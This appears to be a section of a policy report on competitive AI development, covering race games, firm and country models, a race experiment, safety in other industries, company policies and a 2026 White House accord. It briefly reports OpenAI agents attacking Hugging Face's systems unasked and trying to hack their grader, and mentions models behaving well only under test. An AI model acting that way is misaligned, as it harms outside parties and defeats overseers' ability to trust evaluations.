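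Each company wants to hold back if the other does. But if one races, the other may as well race too, because the danger is there anyway. Conitzer compares the companies to neighbours in a shared house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but each may do so if the other already does. Conitzer thinks the neighbours would most likely get into this situation through habit, because they always lit tiny candles and carry on when the shops sell only large ones. This situation is a stag hunt, in which neither side has a reason to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep, so assurance matters more than punishment.

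Adjusting Conitzer's payoffs can also produce chicken, the game in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose one project causes expected damage of 0.5, but two together cause 2, perhaps because hurried rivals take fewer precautions or fight.

| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| A races | 0.5, −0.5 | −1, −1 |

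Here each company wants to race only if the other holds back. Each therefore has a reason to convince its rival that it will race no matter what, and the worst outcome follows if both commit to racing.

A race to build more capable AI could be a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of chicken, depending on how large the danger is and how the dangers from several projects combine. But *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and brinkmanship as chicken.

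### When winning is not worth having

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has argued for several years that AI may not be an arms race. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) begins with a classic arms race, in which building weapons costs one unit and the better-armed country takes everything its rival has, worth ten. A country gains nine if it alone builds, loses ten if only its rival builds, and loses one if both build. Both therefore build, because each does better by building whatever the other does.

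If building AI is instead certain to destroy everything, a country that builds loses 11 and one that holds back loses at most 10, so neither has a reason to build even if its rival does. Grace also considers a 50% chance of disaster. Building alone then has an expected payoff of −1, the average of +9 and −11. Holding back while a rival builds gives −10, and if both build, each gets −6. This is a stag hunt, since each side does best by doing whatever the other does.

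With Grace's payoffs, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and building when a rival does is worthwhile only if it is below 90%. Grace made up these payoffs, so the percentages don't apply to real AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a more general rule for building alone, which is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that limit is 10%.

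This rule leaves out the harm from losing to a rival because it compares building alone with nobody building. That harm does affect how much rivals in a stag hunt must trust each other before holding back. In Grace's 50% game, a country should hold back only if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will. If a rival's safe victory harmed the loser by four units instead of ten, 50% confidence would be enough. Agreements that make losing less harmful could therefore help rivals hold back even if they did not make AI safer.

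In Time magazine in 2023, Grace pointed out that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, and compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but someone may decide to sprint for fear that a clumsier person will. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026) adds that the fact that companies are racing does not prove that racing is in their interest. Cities may likewise compete to pull wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

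Even a fairly small risk can make safety work a better choice than speed. In one of Grace's more detailed examples, an unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, while the rival puts all its effort into speed. The best response is still to put everything into safety, because half of that work also protects the rival's system. This result depends on safety research being easy to share, and a rival might ignore that research.

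Some company leaders describe their position as something like a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, read these remarks as a sign that each firm would prefer to slow down if its rivals did. The remarks are only weak evidence of this, since it is easy to promise conditional restraint when nobody expects the condition to be met.

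### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the hazard rate stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold.

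A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. If they pace themselves, their capabilities rise together with the threshold at speed g, and a firm slightly ahead may wait for the other to catch up.

Suppose the discount rate is 0.10 a year, the net growth rate is 0.06 and the safety speed is 0.5. The firms start level at the safety threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at half of 0.06, or 0.03, and they face no danger. The value of each firm, per dollar of its current annual profit, is

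1 / (0.10 − 0.03) = 14.3

If they race under a constant hazard rate λ, profits grow at 0.06 but continue only while no disaster has happened. The hazard rate therefore acts like extra discounting, and the value is

1 / (0.10 − 0.06 + λ)

Pacing is worth more to the firms only if 0.04 + λ > 0.07, so the hazard rate λ must exceed 0.03.

This condition compares two joint outcomes without checking whether one firm would gain by changing course alone, so it is not the full equilibrium condition. The full analysis has three regions. The last column assumes α = 0.10 and β = 0.04.

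| Hazard rate | What can be an equilibrium | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.03 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 0.05 |

In the middle region, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. If its rival keeps racing, a firm that slows down gets only a brief period of safety and loses its lead. The middle region is wider when profits depend more on being ahead. If α were 0.20 and β were 0.14, net growth would still be 0.06, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard rate of 0.10.

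At hazard rates below 0.03, the firms prefer racing even if they can decide jointly. At 0.02, racing is worth 16.7 to each firm and pacing 14.3, although racing has about an 18% chance of causing disaster within ten years and is almost certain to cause one eventually. The firms accept this because a disaster costs them only their own future profits. If it also cost other people more than about 29 times one firm's starting annual profit, those people's losses would outweigh the firms' combined gain from racing, leaving aside any benefits to customers. An agreement between the firms would not slow them down, since they would agree to race. That would take someone who also counted the losses to everyone else.

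Faster safety progress makes restraint easier in this model. If the threshold rose at 0.8 instead of 0.5, pacing would become an equilibrium at a hazard rate of 0.012, because pacing firms would give up less growth. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research leads labs to speed up, which undoes part of the benefit. The difference arises partly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep the danger at zero by staying at the threshold.

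Firms whose technology is already far beyond what safety research can handle may not be able to return to that threshold. They would still face the danger while safety caught up, and they would lose growth, so the leader may keep racing even if pacing would have been stable earlier. Voluntary pacing in AI therefore depends partly on whether current systems are still close to the threshold.

### Two countries and a moratorium

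Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that no country would stop while its rival continued. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test this claim with a model of two countries that each choose to race or pause. In the model, a racing country that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a pausing country that wins has taken every precaution and there is no danger.

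A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If either country loses control, both suffer a loss of C. Technological uncertainty is represented by σ, and the smaller it is, the more an advantage in speed or skill affects who wins.

Take two equally capable countries with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 5. Each has a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08. The complete game looks like this:

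| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.43, 0.08 |
| A races | 0.08, −0.43 | −0.33, −0.33 |

This is another stag hunt. With the other values unchanged, both countries race if C is below about 1.59, and both pause if it is above 8.86. Between those values, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes, and a country needs less trust in its rival to pause as C rises. If C is 2, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause, but if C is 5, about 20% is enough.

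If one country is more capable and would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause whatever its rival does once C exceeds about 1.35. The weaker country still races until C reaches 3.56, because cutting corners gives it a chance to overtake. Participants who had fallen behind also played less safely in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). When C is above 3.56, both countries pause, whereas equally capable countries are certain to do so only above 8.86.

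The model makes a moratorium look better by assuming that, even when both countries pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence first and does so safely. It therefore supports a slower, more careful contest better than it supports a long ban, under which neither country would get the prize for building one first.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. None of this evidence shows how much of a lead a government would give up to avoid that outcome. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests much more concern about losing the race than about losing control. But they also judge that China does not yet appear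 set on racing to superintelligence. If the situation is a stag hunt, an American sprint could give China a reason to race too.

### Rivals who disagree about the danger

Both countries in this model agree on the cost, C, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work. Suppose instead that one of the two equal countries puts the cost at 5 and the other at 1. The less worried country races whatever the other does, and the worried one then does better by racing too. If the worried country put the cost at 10, it would pause, but its rival would still race.

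Restraint therefore depends heavily on what the least worried serious competitor believes. Better evidence about the danger could help as much as a treaty if it convinced that competitor. Grace observes that people all over the world avoid eating sand without any agreement, because they know it would be bad for them. AI is a harder case while informed people disagree about the risk. Evidence that the danger was smaller than expected would also make racing more attractive.

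Rivals may also disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current measurements are often imprecise. Two countries could look at the same evidence and each conclude it had a good chance of winning.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

A more serious objection concerns secrecy. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without using them. But a country that secretly built and switched on a well-aligned superintelligence might leave its rival no chance to respond.

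*Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines a milder form of secrecy, in which a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them after a fixed delay. A firm can race unseen during the delay and build a lead that its rival can't undo by racing later. In the earlier example, with α at 0.10 and β at 0.04, pacing can survive a delay of up to about nine years if the hazard rate is 0.04, but only about nine months if it is 0.031, just above the level where pacing becomes possible. If the industry moved ten times as fast, with all the rates ten times as high, these limits would shrink to about eleven months and four weeks.

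Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is just high enough to make restraint worthwhile. Firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal progress. But joint racing remains an equilibrium even when the delay is short, so firms would also need to expect restraint from each other.

In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, greater transparency can do harm. A firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is very low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is somewhat higher, firms may be willing to stop at the same moment, but learning quickly what a rival has done gives each firm a reason to wait and check that the other has stopped.

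In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. The firms can stop together if news of a stop takes, on average, less than about seven months or more than about 2.3 years to arrive. Between these limits, the news arrives too slowly to make stopping first worthwhile, but soon enough that each firm would rather wait to see whether its rival stops. The example uses a hazard rate of 1 a year, which is extremely high, so the exact limits mean little for AI. But it suggests that slightly better monitoring might not be enough, and that firms may need to agree on a date for stopping as well as a way to check.

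### More than two rivals

Trust is harder with more rivals because one who goes ahead can be enough to undo the others' restraint. If a developer has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is only 66%. That would be too low to justify restraint in Grace's 50% game if one builder could do as much damage as before. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three labs achieves only about a quarter of what a common limit would.

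*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require all relevant companies and governments to coordinate. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) says that there are many of them and that the number is growing, but it counts universities, open-source communities and companies that only use AI, as well as the leading developers. Many of the groups it counts could not build a dangerous system soon, so they matter less to a short pause.

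A larger group can still hold back if its members can see what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh explain that their result for two perfectly informed firms extends to more firms, because each firm that stops knows the remaining firms will notice, and the last one left also prefers to stop. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) notes that violations are easier to observe when there are only a few labs.

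Voluntary restraint is therefore most plausible while few developers can reach the dangerous level. A long pause would give others time to catch up, especially if chips became cheaper and research kept spreading. The original group would then have to persuade the newcomers to hold back too.

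## What experiments, other industries and AI companies show about competition and safety

The models differ on how rivals react to one another, so this section looks at how real people and companies behave when they compete. The evidence comes from an online race game, older industries such as hospitals and airlines, and what AI companies have written and done since 2025. All of it is indirect, because nobody has watched companies develop the same technology once in competition and once under deliberate steering.

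### A race between paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired up people recruited online to play rival companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average and players didn't know when theirs would end. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

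Each round also paid a few points immediately:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

In a single round, a player earned more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival did. Two players who both chose Unsafe also earned more than two who both chose Safe, so a single round was not a prisoner's dilemma. The reason to choose Safe was the risk of a setback that would wipe out a player's whole payoff. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, and it grew with the share of rounds they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group. In the 60% group, for example, someone who won after playing Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything.

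Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful in the 90% group than in the 60% group, and that a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict how often that person played Unsafe. But Unsafe play was almost equally common in the two groups, with a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations, and taste for risk had no reliable effect. Players in the 10% group did choose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added that group only after seeing how people behaved in the first two.

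The rules may help to explain why the difference between 60% and 90% mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. The risk of a setback is then only 10% even in the 90% group, which gives an expected payoff of about 99 points. A single Unsafe move against a careful rival therefore raised a player's expected payoff substantially in every group. But if both players choose Unsafe throughout, each can expect only about 7 points in the 90% group.

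The better-known findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after their predictions failed. These cover 2,888 decisions by 338 of the 471 people recruited. In one version, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. This fits the idea that recklessness spreads between competitors.

The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose Unsafe is weaker, although the paper takes its title from this effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, which was barely statistically significant, and by about a fifth in another, which was not significant. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do it again when they were ahead. In a simpler version that doesn't let the effect of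 a lead vary with previous choices, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices.

The researchers had also committed in advance to an analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others. In that analysis, a rival's Unsafe move raises the odds that a player chooses Unsafe by about a third, compared with a near doubling in the most similar of the later analyses. Both this effect and the effect of race position narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction to rivals may come from reckless players happening to be paired together.

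Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either Safe or Unsafe. When payoffs strongly influence which strategies spread, always playing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%. Starting Unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting Safe and then copying does best at 90%. The model roughly matches the behaviour of the three groups, but its designers chose the strategies after seeing that behaviour, so the match doesn't independently test the model.

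Every player in the experiment had a rival and only the size of the risk varied, so the results can't show that competition makes people less careful. To test that, researchers would need a comparison group that played alone for similar rewards, or that shared the prize equally however they finished. Reckless players also endangered nobody but themselves. AI companies that can harm outsiders may have less reason for caution than these players had, though they must also consider lawyers, regulators and their reputations. The experiment is best read as modest evidence about how people behave once they are in a race.

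### When competition makes an industry safer

Studies of other industries can compare places with more competition and places with less. They find that competition can push safety in either direction.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed considerably more of the cars they tested. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and the people who breathed the exhaust had no say in which station a driver used. Because the state restricted what stations could charge, leniency was one of the few ways to attract business.

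English hospitals show the opposite. From 2006, the government encouraged patients to choose among hospitals and fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals had to compete on other things. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals in areas where competition was feasible with hospitals that had few potential rivals, before and after the change. Death rates fell more where there was more scope for competition, and the hospitals there did not spend more.

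An earlier English reform had worse results. In the 1990s, hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought their services. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found in *Competition and Quality* that competition during this period shortened waiting times but raised death rates after heart attacks. Hospitals put shorter waits ahead of patients' survival because buyers could see waiting times but there were no public figures on deaths.

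Evidence from airlines suggests that competition can also affect safety by reducing profits. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that lower profits went with more accidents, particularly at the smaller airlines. This is only indirect evidence about competition, because the study examined profits. But if competition lowers profits so much that an airline spends less on maintenance or training, it can make flying more dangerous, even though passengers care a great deal about crashes. A competitive industry with healthy profits would not have that problem.

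These cases differ too much to average their effects, but they suggest what to look for in AI. Competition helps when buyers want safety, can recognise it and can switch suppliers. It does harm when buyers benefit from lax safety that hurts other people, or can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one.

AI has some of each. A business will soon notice if an AI system deletes its files or invents legal cases, and it can switch to another supplier, so competition should make products more reliable in everyday use. But few buyers can tell whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves well only while being tested. Some would prefer a model with fewer restrictions, much as drivers wanted a lenient test. The worst accidents would also mainly harm people who hadn't bought the product.

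Public information could bring the two closer together, since a company gains little from being safer if nobody outside can tell. But in August 2026, the White House decided not to publish its framework for vetting the most advanced models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. This makes it harder for customers to judge how much passing the evaluation means.

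### Competing on safety, with an insurer watching

Defenders of competition can point out that markets have made many dangerous products safer, with some help from the courts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) supports this argument most strongly for product accidents, which harm a company's own customers. A company that sells a dangerous product loses sales as well as lawsuits, so market pressure and legal liability both push it toward safety. When an accident harms outsiders, the company may lose few customers, so most of the pressure has to come from liability.

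Liability is a weak deterrent when a company could cause more damage than it is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $2 billion a year would cost the company more than it saved, even though it would prevent $10 billion a year in expected harm. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it couldn't pay the full damages.

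If the law required this company to insure itself against the full trillion dollars, the insurer would have to charge about $10 billion a year, and far less if the company installed the safeguard, so the company would want to install it. Insurers can also inspect their clients, refuse to cover reckless ones, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Trout gives examples of insurers doing such things in other industries.

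Insurance also gives a company less reason to prevent accidents, because the insurer will pay for them. It therefore improves safety only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this loss of caution, which they don't always do. Trout reports that insurers have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. They have also set premiums too low to win market share, so competition can cause the same trouble among insurers as among the companies they insure.

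Trout therefore proposes a law requiring the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents with a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its clients). The insurer would price risk using market methods, but it would set the terms for every major developer, so the scheme is closer to a common rule than to unregulated competition. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which did not fund the research but would presumably welcome more demand for insurance.

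No insurer could cover the worst outcomes, because a trillion-dollar loss is more than any ordinary insurer could pay and human extinction would leave nobody to make a claim. Insurance could still reduce the risk of such a disaster if the safeguards against it also prevented smaller accidents. It would help much less with dangers that came without warning, since insurers learn largely from past losses.

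Some AI companies have tried to make safety a selling point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's aim since its founding as a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be careful. Anthropic's commercial success shows that a company can advertise its caution and still prosper, but not that the caution caused the success or made rivals safer. In the same essay, Amodei concludes that investing in safety is no longer enough and that companies must also slow down.

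### What companies have written about their rivals

The clearest evidence that competition affects AI companies' safety policies is that the policies mention rivals. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures described might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

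Anthropic went further by changing a commitment to pause training. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required a pause if the company's systems became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The third version, from February 2026, replaced this requirement with two lists, one of measures Anthropic would take alone and one of measures it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

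A player in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma reasons this way, but it is hard to say how much competition alone explains. Anthropic also cited the difficulty of measuring dangerous capabilities and the lack of government action. A company that simply found its promises too burdensome might also cite its rivals, because that sounds better. The clauses also describe what a company may do in the future. Showing that competition had made a particular model more dangerous would require evidence that a company dropped a safeguard it would otherwise have kept.

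In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. People familiar with the work blamed the pressure to keep up with competitors, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both explanations could be true, and the shorter testing reduced safety only if it missed problems that longer testing would have found.

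A more serious accusation came in September 2026, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the story appeared halfway through an event at which OpenAI was presenting many new products. Rivalry is a plausible explanation given the timing, but managers also ignore warnings because they are overconfident or because most previous warnings came to nothing, and a monopolist could make the same mistake. We would need records of why the executives rejected the warnings to distinguish between these explanations.

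### The September calls for a slowdown

Amodei published the essay in September 2026, after AI had begun to speed up its own development considerably and, that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and they also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

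The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees' to check safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It left the limits on the rate of progress to be agreed with others, with government help where the law would otherwise hinder an agreement.

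Within a day, leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that development should slow down. Connor Martin, a national security fellow, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies seem to see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown, which suggests that investors would punish one even if managers sincerely wanted it.

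The steps Anthropic took alone and those it made conditional fit the models fairly well. Letting in evaluators may be inconvenient, but it needn't make a company fall behind, whereas slowing down alone might. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a self-interested company in the lead might propose the same thing, because a limit on everyone also protects whoever is ahead. Agreement among rivals is therefore stronger evidence that each fears falling behind than that each would accept a strict limit.

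Competition also seems not to be the only thing that sets the pace. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning later ones. By this account, Anthropic would have had little reason to slow down then even without rivals. Companies may also accept small delays voluntarily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's share listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu reports that it was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Parekh (2026) mentions in the newsletter post *AI* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of a waiting period that Amodei would like the law to require.

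### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord is not only about superintelligence.

The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether those controls work, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). They also promised to try to keep their systems from hacking into others in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The one-page document leaves open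 the possibility that these steps will become law. It sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI, so Gan expects it to lower risk without slowing the race.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before, so it is hard to credit the accord with new safety measures so far. Amodei described it as only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on the internet and society, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would require liability, regulation and a fundamental change to the race.

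Auditors could still make competition safer by making good safety work easier to recognise, but only if customers, insurers or rivals learn what the auditors found. The accord sends the reports to the company's own board. The emissions tests also suggest that if each company chooses and pays its own auditor, auditors may compete for clients by being lenient, much as the testing stations in New York did. A public body could avoid this by assigning auditors to companies or by checking a sample of the audits.

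The accord also covers only American companies. In the same week, Trump rejected calls to cooperate with China (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Less than three weeks after the heads of the leading companies had called for a slowdown, they had a voluntary agreement on internal controls, but they had not agreed on how fast to develop AI and had no prospect of doing so with their main foreign competitors.

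The public was more favourable to slowing down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken about a week before the accord, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. The Straits Times also reports growing local opposition to data centres. Such opposition can affect companies through elections and permits even when it has little effect on sales. People who never buy an AI product can still vote, so politics may be a better way than the market to act on worries about harm to outsiders.

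### What experts believe

Some researchers have asked experts how dangerous they think competition in AI is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. In this method, participants give anonymous ratings and reasons over several rounds and can change their answers after reading what the others wrote.

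The experts rated 24 risks from AI over the following five years, assuming that organisations and governments carried on roughly as before. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, tied for highest with AI systems that possess dangerous capabilities. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. If organisations and governments adopted practical safety measures, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell to between 5% and 10%, while five other risks remained above 10%.

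These numbers are less alarming than they may sound, because the panel used "catastrophic" more broadly than this report does elsewhere. An outcome could qualify by causing more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or very severe damage to something like democracy. The internet takeover that Amodei fears would qualify on financial losses alone, though it would fall far short of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues also stress that the percentages summarise experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies.

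The survey's definition of competitive dynamics also assumes part of what is in dispute. It describes developers or states racing for advantage and thereby "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Experts judged how bad the results of such a race might be. They were not asked whether steering would make the same technology safer. Power centralisation, which some forms of steering could worsen, also ranked among the five most severe risks and stayed above 10% even with the practical safety measures in place.

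## How competition could gradually remove what people value

The dangers described so far mostly come from haste, as when a company skips a safety test or a country loses control of a system it rushed to finish. Competition might also do permanent harm without any accident. If people, companies or states that give up something valuable grow faster than those that keep it, the valuable thing may slowly disappear even though nobody wanted it to. Bostrom (2004) gave an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution*, and later writers have applied it to companies, AI systems and governments.

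### Bostrom's argument

The argument rests on three premises: whatever reproduces or grows fastest comes to hold most of the world's resources, the fastest-growing forms of life may lack consciousness or enjoyment, and only a singleton could permanently change which traits competition rewards. If all three are true, a world without a singleton will eventually lose most of what makes it worth having.

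Bostrom thinks human behaviour is only a temporary exception to what seems to be a rule, that those who reproduce fastest come to dominate. He observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and few men do. Human desires evolved before sperm banks and contraception existed, and selection has not yet adapted them to either. Humans also reproduce slowly, which has let economies grow faster than populations and average incomes rise.

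Neither of these would hold back uploads, which are minds copied from human brains into computers. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and each copy would be an adult from the start, so the population might double within days. Unless someone limited copying, average income would fall to little more than the cost of running a mind. Settling space would only delay this, because even if colonists spread at the speed of light, their resources would grow far more slowly than a population that kept doubling.

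Bostrom describes two ways in which such a world could lose its value. In one, uploads save money by renting parts of their thinking. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts rents an arithmetic module, then a language module, and eventually an executive module that makes its personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing all their own thinking are less efficient, and rivals gradually replace them. The result could be an economy of specialised modules that is more intelligent than anything alive today but contains no conscious being.

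In the other scenario, the workers are conscious but do nothing but work. Love, humour, art and games were compatible with success in the human past, but they may not be in future. The most competitive life might consist of endless drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom does not predict either outcome, and says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution leads to either by default. He argues against being confident that evolution will keep producing better things just because it has so far. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to notice if evolution had gone badly enough.

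Bostrom's case for a singleton begins with the difficulty of preventing joyless or mindless competitors from appearing. Perfect copying would not prevent them, since minds can also change through learning or by combining modules, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure to have more copies of themselves. He therefore prefers to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising minds that keep their consciousness and pleasures. But a country that did this would grow more slowly than one that didn't, so the same selection would start again among countries. A singleton would have no outside rivals and could keep these policies permanently, though he concedes that it might also make a permanent global tyranny more likely.

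### How quickly a small disadvantage adds up

Suppose that 99% of a population follows a way of life that costs it 2 percentage points of growth a year. Its followers outnumber everyone else by 99 to 1 at first, and that ratio shrinks by about 2% a year. The two groups are equal after t years, when

99 × e^(−0.02t) = 1

which gives t = ln(99)/0.02, or about 230 years. After another 230 years, only 1% of the population still follows the original way of life.

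| Share at the start | Growth gap | Time to fall to half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 points a year | 230 years |
| 99.99% | 2 points a year | 460 years |
| 99% | 2 points a week | 4.4 years |
| 99% | 2 points a day | 230 days |

Making the fast-growing minority a hundred times smaller only doubles the delay. Faster copying has a much larger effect. A population that doubles every week has a continuous growth rate of about 69% a week. Growing two percentage points slower than that would be a slight handicap, but it would cause a group with 99% of the population to lose its majority in under five years. Resources would run out before then and stop the doubling, but the shares could keep changing after total growth had stopped if the more efficient kind kept replacing the other.

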